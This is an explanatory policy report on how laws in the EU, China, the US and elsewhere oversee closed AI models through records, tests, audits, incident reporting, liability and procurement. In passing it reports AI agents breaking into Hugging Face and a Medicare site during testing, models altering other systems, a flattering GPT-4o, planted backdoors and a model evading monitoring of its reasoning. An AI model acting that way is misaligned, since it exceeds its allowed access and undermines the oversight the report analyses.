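| | EU code of practice | A report on each advanced model | July 10, 2025 | Voluntary way to comply with the act |
| Output tests | China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Passing marks on sampled questions | November 1, 2025 | Recommended, but used in compulsory registration |
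| Incident reporting | California's SB 53 | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | January 1, 2026 | Binding |
| | New York's RAISE Act | A report within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 | Binding from that date |
| | White House statement | Immediate disclosure | October 9, 2026 | Described as mandatory, with no stated penalty |
| | NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Ten steps for handling incidents | October 16, 2026 | Voluntary |
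| Liability | EU Directive 2024/2853 | Compensation for harm from defective products | Products marketed after December 9, 2026 | Binding through national law |
| | Law Commission proposals, England and Wales | Treating software and AI as products | Consultation until January 14, 2027 | Proposal |
| Procurement | US order on language models | Documents from vendors | July 23, 2025 | Binding on federal agencies |
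| | US order on DeepSeek | Removal of its products | Published October 20, 2026 | Binding on civilian agencies |

### Records and tests in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models, on the European market. Article 53 of the consolidated text requires these providers to keep a technical file on how they trained and tested each model and what the tests found. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, can ask for the file. Providers must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, and publish a summary of the training content.

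The benefits agency's supplier could use this rule to get an explanation from the developer. The agency only uses the finished product, so it directly receives only the public summary under Article 53. That summary is unlikely to show whether the model learned from superseded benefit rules.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. These providers must test their models, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the servers they run on.

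The act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The European Commission's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to giving the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release an advanced model, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it gets an interim version first. Providers can black out passages only where a national security law requires it. Signatories must also keep a detailed description of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards for at least 10 years and hand it over on request. Anthropic,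 a signatory, withholds its models' architecture from METR's resident evaluators but has promised to describe it to the AI Office.

If a provider deliberately changes a released model and the change seriously weakens its case that the risks are acceptable, the code also requires the provider to reassess them and update the report before releasing the changed version. The agency would gain little from this rule because the code's specified risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A compressed model that made more mistakes in benefit letters would probably not trigger an update.

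The AI Office started checking compliance within weeks of gaining the power to fine. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to August 24, 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers and August 29 was a Saturday. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of August 29.

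According to Mondaq, developers of advanced models received questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. A separate set of questions went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined informal talks with the office. The Commission was still reviewing the replies on October 11. Arab 48 notes that receiving a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

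If the replies are unsatisfactory, the Commission has several further powers.

1. Under Article 91, it can demand more documents or information. Each request must state its purpose, its legal basis and a deadline.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the act's scientific panel.
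3. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Misleading answers and refusal of access are separate grounds for a fine, so the Commission does not have to prove that a model is dangerous before it fines a provider for hiding records. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

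An evaluation under Article 92 can involve access to much more than documents. The article mentions source code, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the weights, the servers that host the model and any access the provider's employees have. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a check on whether a filter works would probably not justify a demand for the weights. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluation, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the test questions and prepare answers.

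In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a spokesman reminded developers on September 11 that the Commission could recall models. The Commission was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, it depends largely on what providers and outside experts tell it.

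A provider's documents can't reveal a fault that the provider never looked for. When OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o, none of its release tests measured flattery, so even complete and accurate documents would not have included the problem. Documents would also omit a backdoor that an outsider had planted through the training data without the provider noticing.

### Output tests in China

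China's rules rely more heavily on a model's answers. A company whose public generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The assessment follows GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. GB/T standards are formally recommendations, but a company that ignored this one would probably have trouble registering.

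TC260-003 requires the provider to compile at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and incitement to subversion. The tester draws at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse. The tester draws at least 300, and the model must refuse 95% of the sample. The other contains acceptable questions about sensitive subjects such as Chinese politics and history, and the model may refuse at most 5% of a sample of the same size. This stops a provider from passing by blocking every sensitive subject.

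A sample of 1,000 questions measures common failures well. A service that gives unacceptable answers 8% of the time would pass about 99% of such tests, and one that does so 12% of the time would pass only about 3%. But the provider can test itself with questions it wrote and could train the model on them beforehand. The regulator receives the assessment report, the question bank and the list of blocked keywords, and can also send the service questions of its own. If a service breaks the rules, the authorities can order corrections or suspend it.

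The assessment also includes a check of the training data, which outsiders cannot do through the interface. The tester draws at least 4,000 items at random, and at least 96% must be acceptable. This check can expose a badly chosen source but not a small attack. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, the 250 harmful documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If all the documents were about the same length, a sample of 4,000 would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

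A question bank also does not test behavior outside ordinary conversation. OpenAI's research model could have passed every question in the bank and still broken into Hugging Face during an internal test.

### Audits

An audit requirement makes the developer submit to a check by someone else. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires independent outside evaluators for advanced models, with two exemptions. A provider can claim one if its model is about as safe as another that has already complied, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must justify the exemption in its Model Report, so the AI Office can see which audits did not take place and why. A provider that breaks a commitment under the code risks a fine under the AI Act only if it does not meet the act's requirements by other means.

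The code defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the provider for money, operations or management and is free to reach its own conclusions. Separately, when the Commission appoints experts to carry out evaluations under Article 92, it must consider any contract they have had with any AI provider during at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI would therefore count even if the Commission wanted it to examine a Google model. The Commission could still appoint Apollo, but it may have to choose between evaluators with experience inside AI developers and those with no recent ties to them.

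US states have also considered audit rules, including Illinois in SB 315 and California in SB 813 and AB 1405. An early version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify developers, giving those developers a defence against some injury claims. A mistaken certificate could then have weakened the case of someone harmed by the model. AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report auditor misconduct to that agency.

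An audit rule's usefulness depends on the access and records it gives the auditor. The rule also has to require another audit when the model changes.

### Incident reports

California's SB 53 requires developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

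The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of weights or loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk, such as help with a biological weapon, also counts. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI may not have had to report it unless the agents' behavior met the conditions for deception.

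The EU code can require a report even when there is no injury. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. On July 20, OpenAI recognised its part in the Hugging Face attack, so its report would have been due by July 25.

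The provider's first report on a serious incident covers the dates, the harm, the model involved and the events that led to the incident. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the cause, including the inputs the model received and the outputs that led to the harm. The AI Office can therefore learn a good deal about a failure from the provider's logs without examining the model. The office also has a standard form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

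If the agent's access to the Australian Medicare site counted as a serious breach under the code, OpenAI's report would have been due around August 20, three weeks before the company told the agency that runs the site. But the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and the code doesn't require the provider to warn the victim.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the limit to 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since October 1, South Korea has required certain online service providers to report cybersecurity incidents within 24 hours, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). That rule covers cybersecurity in general and is not specific to AI. On November 10, Australia set out plans for AI incident reporting.

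The deadlines in California, New York and the EU code all start when the developer discovers an incident, so none would have helped OpenAI find the Medicare access sooner. To improve detection, the EU code has signatories look for incidents in police reports, news stories and research papers, and tell outsiders how to report them. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, which could help if employees know of an incident their company has not reported.

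The US federal position is less clear. On October 9, after Anthropic reported that its models had misused government websites, the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave Axios a statement. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, says the force described notification as a national security obligation. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin says the statement called on companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. The statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement, and it is unclear which statute, if any, makes the duty binding.

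A week later the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody asked for. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting during training and testing, when the break-ins of 2026 happened.

The task force may produce something firmer. It adopted its charter on October 15, and Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is to build a reporting system for developers (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force has 120 days, ending on February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss new laws at its first meeting. On November 4, Michael promised that within a week or two the force would set out all the laws that apply to AI developers (The Straits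 Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*).

### Compensation for harm

Liability law applies after someone has been hurt. The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software as a product, including software that runs on the maker's servers. Injured people do not have to prove that the maker was careless, but they must show that the product was defective, which is difficult when the maker holds all the records. The directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions are meant to solve this problem.

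Suppose a home-control app that goes on sale in March 2027 uses a closed model to run the customer's boiler. The app heats the water to 70°C, and a resident suffers burns that cost her €18,000 in treatment and lost wages. She sues the app's maker.

1. She has to prove the damage, a defect in the app and a causal link between them. Medical bills and pay slips prove the damage.
2. To obtain evidence about the defect, she first has to make her claim plausible. The boiler's memory shows the 70°C setting, and the app's history contains no request for it from anyone in the household.
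3. At her request, the court orders the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has. This could include the model's commands to the boiler, the standing instructions, the model version and the safety test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can limit who sees trade secrets.
4. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the app was defective. Overheated water typically causes burns, so the court can presume the causal link as well.
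5. If the maker discloses everything but her expert still cannot explain the command, she can argue that the technology is too complex for her to prove her case without excessive difficulty. If the court agrees, and she shows that a defect is likely, it must presume one. The same rule applies to the causal link.
6. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that a visitor changed the setting at the boiler.

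The resident may have an easier route, because the directive also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or failed to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

None of these steps requires the court to understand the weights. A maker can use good logs to defend itself and is likely to lose if it refuses to produce them. But the disclosure duty covers only evidence the defendant has, so if the model's developer holds the crucial log, the resident may have to sue the developer too, as the maker of a defective component.

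A backdoor could also defeat the claim because a maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. An app maker with black-box access might cite the theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues on undetectable backdoors, but the court would also have to consider what the model's developer could have found in its records.

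The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a claimant who lost €400 a month because the benefits agency's model misread her file would have to rely on other law. Hugging Face could not claim under it either, because only individuals can. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers injuries caused by a chatbot's bad advice.

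The Law Commission of England and Wales proposed similar changes in October, including a presumption of defect where the evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain.

### Conditions of purchase

A government can also set conditions on the models it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, a US order of July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the order, the budget office's guidance to agencies must, where practicable, avoid requiring vendors to disclose model weights. Vendors can instead provide the system prompt, specifications or test results.

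The budget office's guidance, memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025, lists what agencies should normally get, including the vendor's rules for acceptable use, a summary of the model and its tests, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies that need more can ask about training, test results, filters and changes made by resellers. If a vendor breaks the contract's neutrality terms and doesn't correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

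When it renews its contract, the benefits agency could ask for similar documents, notice of model changes, and permission to rerun its 1,000 old claims before each update. India's telecoms regulator published draft guidelines in October that would give operators contractual audit rights over AI suppliers, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin.

A purchaser can also exclude a supplier altogether. The US Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including other companies' products that use its technology. An agency can easily find an app with DeepSeek's name on it, but it would need a record of where a supplier's model came from to tell whether it was built from DeepSeek's open weights.

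These conditions bind only companies that want the contract. A small agency may have to accept a developer's standard terms. Contract terms also protect the buyer rather than outsiders whose systems the developer's agents might enter.

### Claims made to consumers

Consumer protection law lets an authority compare a company's public claims with its records. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC is seeking documents about security incidents and safeguards, and marketing and privacy materials. The FTC also plans to question senior executives, according to an unnamed source cited by Axios.

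Suppose a company advertises that people constantly monitor its agents, but its records show that nobody read the alerts for three weeks. The FTC could challenge the advertisement as deceptive without seeing the model's weights. For a first deceptive claim, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and the company can be fined for violating that order.

Eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits on October 14 alleging that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 23, making similar claims about safety and reliability and alleging that they failed to disclose risks to users, including children. As of late November, the courts had not decided any of these cases. State penalties can be very large. In an unrelated case in October, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceptive statements about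 privacy and other practices, and Meta said it would appeal.

The Justice Department could also open criminal investigations. The National Law Review reports that the department has formed a task force to coordinate its AI cases, including those involving fraud and misuse by foreign states. The task force will also write guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate companies' compliance measures, which may give developers a reason to improve their logs and incident procedures.

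Deception cases depend on what a company told its customers or concealed from them, so they are poorly suited to harm to someone who never used the product, such as the owner of a website that an agent entered during training. They also usually come after the harm, because authorities need a complaint, a leak or a published incident to know which records to request. If a company makes few promises about safety, authorities have less to compare with its records, although they can still allege that it treated consumers unfairly.

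## Arguments for and against regulating closed models

Few of the binding duties on AI developers in December 2026 came from the US federal government. Its September accord with leading companies was voluntary, but Democrats will have a chance to set firmer rules when they take control of Congress in 2027, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A bill already drafted in the Senate would create a duty of care for AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House bill would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

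### The case for legal duties

The main argument for regulation starts from what outsiders cannot inspect.

1. A flaw in a closed model can harm its buyers and people who have never used it.
2. Only the developer can examine the weights, training data and logs that might reveal the flaw.
3. The developer bears only part of the cost of the harm, so it has too little reason to look.
4. The law should therefore require the developer to look for such flaws, reduce them and report them.

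MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for all developers of the most advanced models, according to AP. Even companies that oppose restrictions on AI largely accept that closed models are hard for outsiders to check. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, warns that these models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

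The third premise is that a developer's financial incentives can differ from the public interest. Suppose a full search of a developer's logs would cost €2 million and prevent €5 million of harm, but the developer would bear only €500,000 of that harm, through lost customers. A company that considered only its own costs would not search, although the search would save the public more than it cost.

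Opponents of regulation can reply that the fear of losing customers is often enough to make companies fix faults. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, after users complained. But that pressure works only for faults that users notice. It gave OpenAI no reason to search its logs for the access to Australia's Medicare site, which nobody outside the company had detected.

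Officials do not have to inspect a model to regulate the company that runs it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists serious failures that have little to do with a model's properties. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to vet new staff, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. If a company's conduct causes many of the serious risks, and regulators can detect that conduct from the company's records and the results of its actions, the law can reduce those risks without requiring the developer to hand over the weights.

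However, records are unlikely to expose a planted backdoor or an untested ability, and they may become less informative. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of whether the model could evade oversight. If investigators cannot rely on written reasoning, they will more often need to examine activations or experiment with the model. EU law already allows the Commission to demand this kind of access.

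Leaving the weights with the developer also avoids creating new targets for thieves. Suppose each holder of a copy has a 2% chance of having it stolen each year, independently of the others. If ten regulators held copies as well as the developer, the chance of at least one theft would rise from 2% to about 20%. A regulator with few specialists would gain little in return, because analysing billions of weights takes rare expertise. NTIA's *Recommendations* acknowledged in 2024 that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks from foundation models. The House bill allows for such a shortage by letting a developer release its model if the government misses the review deadline.

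Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, points out that thieves can also get weights from the developer, for example through bribery or blackmail. That is a reason to protect the developer's copy better, but it doesn't justify making more copies. The shortage of specialists is a harder problem, because officials who cannot interpret weights may also struggle with thousands of pages of test results selected by the developer. They could manage without experts in activations, but they would still need people who can tell when an important test is missing.

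### Drugs and banks

Drug regulators and bank supervisors have long overseen products that customers cannot inspect. A company that wants to sell a new drug tells the regulator what the drug contains and how it is made, and submits its trial results. The trials resemble black-box tests because doctors give patients the drug and record what happens, sometimes without fully understanding how it works. Trials also miss rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug.

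A successful drug trial protects later patients because the manufacturer keeps making the same drug, and inspectors can check it against the approved formula. A test of a closed model offers little comparable protection unless records show which version, system prompt and filters the evaluators tested, and which ones customers are using now. The weights alone would not supply that information, because they identify the model but not the prompt and filters used with it.

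Ball and Ramakrishnan think banks are a better comparison than drugmakers. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A hosted model is more like the bank's product because its developer can change it every day.

A bank customer who withdraws €100 from a cash machine every week learns that the machine works, but not whether the bank could survive heavy losses. An examiner can find that out from the bank's books. Similarly, the benefits agency could not tell from its trial on 1,000 old claims whether the developer had isolated its test agents from the internet. Both comparisons support outside-the-box access more than testing by queries alone.

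Access to records does not guarantee good supervision, though. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 even though examiners could see its books. Bank examiners have accounting rules that let them calculate how large a loss a bank could absorb, but AI regulators have no comparable way to turn a developer's test results and transcripts into a measure of risk.

### When a pass makes people careless

A compulsory test could do harm if buyers trust it too much. Tests that only query a model miss rare and hidden faults, so a buyer who takes a pass as proof of safety may drop precautions that would have caught those faults. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model cannot be safe in itself, because a widely used system needs continuous monitoring.

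Suppose the benefits agency's model makes serious errors in 1% of its 10,000 monthly letters, and clerks catch 90% of those errors, so ten bad letters a month reach claimants. A new official test then leads the developer to halve the error rate. But because the model passed the test, the clerks check less carefully and catch only half of the remaining errors. Claimants now receive 25 bad letters a month, even though the model makes fewer errors.

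A regulator can reduce this danger by limiting what a pass means. It could publish the version tested, the date, the kinds of claim and the upper bound on the error rate, and forbid the developer to advertise the model as "approved". Legislators could also make sure that a pass does not protect the developer from lawsuits. The agency would still have to check its letters even if the model passed.

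### Uses, models or companies

Howard would regulate the use of AI but not its development. He argues that a model only turns one set of numbers into another and cannot cause harm until somebody uses it. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so he would hold people responsible for harmful applications. He would also require disclosure, and sometimes safety checks, before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

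Such a law would make the benefits agency answerable for a model whose training it knows almost nothing about. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, can arise during training, and that users can do little to detect them. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing, before any customer was involved. Legislators could count internal testing as a "use", but that would be regulating development.

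Rules about use can also be very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect people's access to jobs or services. A company might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the post.

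Legislators can instead apply duties to models with certain properties, but the right properties are hard to choose. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. That threshold would almost certainly have excluded OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many of the most advanced models in mathematics and coding. Officials would also have had to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power a developer used to generate training data. A law that applied only to models with known dangerous behaviour would give developers a reason not to look for such behaviour.

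Ball and Ramakrishnan would place duties on the largest developers as companies rather than on individual models. The duties might cover, for example, companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop the most advanced systems. The law could require each covered company to report regularly on any dangerous abilities or tendencies it finds in its models, and on how it looked for them. It would not need to define what counts as a new model, which helps when one product name can cover several versions.

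A developer might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing $1.8 billion of spending among three subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking law already deals with companies under common control. If dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, the threshold would also miss many of the small developers that make them, and they admit they have no very good answer to this problem. Small resellers that advertise one model and serve another would fall below the threshold too, so some duties would still have to apply to whoever runs the service.

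*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) notes that Ball has since joined OpenAI. Such a rule would probably cover the company.

A law can fail to cover the event that inspired it if its criteria are badly chosen. Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of certain systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers only systems that cost over $100 million in computing power to train, and a company offering such a system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might not have applied to the break-in, which began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model.

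### Developers' own controls and existing law

The developer of a closed model can monitor its customers, ban those who misuse it and withdraw the model, so opponents of regulation argue that further rules add little. Stout writes that the company behind an interface can see new accounts, payment details and patterns of queries long before any regulator could. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused Claude, including in ways that could support biological weapons development.

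Stout argues that closed-model developers may be "least-cost avoiders", meaning the parties that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Legal scholars often use that idea to decide who should pay when the harm occurs, so his premise supports imposing a duty on developers at least as well as it supports leaving them alone. A company that can monitor its customers may still save money by doing it badly, and outsiders cannot easily tell because the company holds the logs. Monitoring customers also does not control the developer's own test agents.

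Existing law gives developers some reason to be careful. NTIA noted that several enforcement agencies believe their powers cover AI, for example in discrimination cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that identity fraud is illegal whether or not the criminal uses AI, and that American law already recognises a duty to take reasonable care. A new duty of care like the one in the Senate draft might therefore change less than it seems to. If the draft also overrode California's law, a general standard could replace the state's reporting rule, which sets fixed deadlines.

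However, people can sue only if they know that something happened to them and can connect it to a particular company. Nobody could have sued over the access to the Medicare site while neither the Australian government nor OpenAI knew about it. Rules on record-keeping and incident reports could give victims and enforcement agencies the facts they need to use existing law.

### Costs for smaller competitors

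A fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If the rules cost every developer €5 million a year, a company with €20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of it on compliance, while one with €50 million would spend 10%. Howard considers licences especially harmful, because newcomers would need permission to compete. Established companies would also have a strong reason to influence the board that grants licences.

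Large developers have a commercial interest in such barriers. A Mozilla report from September estimated that leading open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told the publication that he thought many views about AI safety were "very genuinely held", but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to cheaper competitors. This commercial interest gives legislators a reason to check independently any threshold or test that those companies propose, although it doesn't make the companies' arguments wrong.

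Legislators can spare small developers by setting a high threshold and choosing cheaper duties, such as incident reports, over licences. This would not fully protect the benefits agency's supplier, because a large developer could raise its prices to cover its costs. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes to support competition more directly. Large developers want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models passed independent risk evaluations.

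### The dispute over open-weight models

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed almost as well as the leading American models and cost much less. Stout writes that the White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and that the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's success set off an industry campaign to defend open weights.

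More than 200 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the industry letter of July 24. They argue that many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, while depending on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They therefore want the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

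Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on Anthropic's website on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He said that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals. Instead, he called for compulsory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also doubted that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. He feared, for example, that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence against it would take years.

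The White House's voluntary review of advanced models would leave out open-weight models, according to three unnamed people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering models made by US companies and reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese models are also exempt.

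MacCarthy criticised the exemption on August 13, citing Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no reason why this should excuse the newer model from the same testing.

A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which refers to models altered to stop refusing requests. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards through distillation or fine-tuning. This comparison is weak because a closed model's developer can refuse a fine-tuning request or close a suspicious account.

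A better answer is to test an open model with its safeguards removed. If it still gives no dangerous help, users can do little damage by removing them. If it does, the regulator needs to know before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models, while a regulator can require the developer of a closed model to keep monitoring it. An agency that runs open weights on its own servers also has less need to be told about changes.

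Failing a test would have little effect if the government could not keep the model off the market. MacCarthy argues that a ban could cover the websites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run models, even if some people still found copies elsewhere. Stout doubts that such a ban would survive in court, because the US law that the government might use exempts informational materials. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right points in the supply chain. MacCarthy and Amodei think effective control would also need international cooperation, including with China.

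Audits of closed models can give advance warning about open ones. In 2024, NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them for the time being, and require audits of certain closed models where it had the authority, because the abilities of the best closed models indicate what open models will soon be able to do. NTIA calls the time open models take to catch up the "policymaking runway". If Mozilla's estimate of about four months is right, a 60-day government review, the longest the House bill allows, would use up about half of it.

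### Keeping opaque models out of critical uses

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, argues that models whose origins nobody can check are too dangerous to use for military intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

1. Military and safety-critical systems need traceability, a documented history of every component, so that buyers can establish that nobody has tampered with them.
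2. Commercial foundation models lack this history, because they learn from vast amounts of web data and from the ratings of people whom the buyer cannot identify.
3. Armed forces may therefore need to keep commercial models separate from their own systems.

An enemy could use either the web data or the ratings to plant a backdoor. *Mind the Gap* also warns that these models learn from personal data, which an enemy could extract and use to choose targets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that four commercial models under contract to the US Defense Department would probably not meet the usual thresholds for critical military use, according to an article on the institute's website. The effects could spread beyond the armed forces, since military safety standards can set precedents for civilian systems, as *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025)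 points out.

The experiments with poisoned training data support the concern about tampering, but separate military models would solve only part of the problem. *Mind the Gap* concedes that these models would still make mistakes and could reveal training data through their answers. Switching to a commercial open-weight model would not help much either, since developers often release weights without the training data. The argument is therefore more about missing records than closed weights.

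A government that excludes one supplier may also just turn to another. In March 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought to restrict the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The designation was unrelated to traceability. Tech Policy Press reports that OpenAI stepped in within hours, so the department replaced one closed model with another.

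Outside the military, legislators would have to decide which uses are critical. A badly worded letter from a benefits agency does little harm, but a wrongly stopped payment could cause someone to lose their home. A narrow exclusion could let the model draft letters but not decide claims or change payments.

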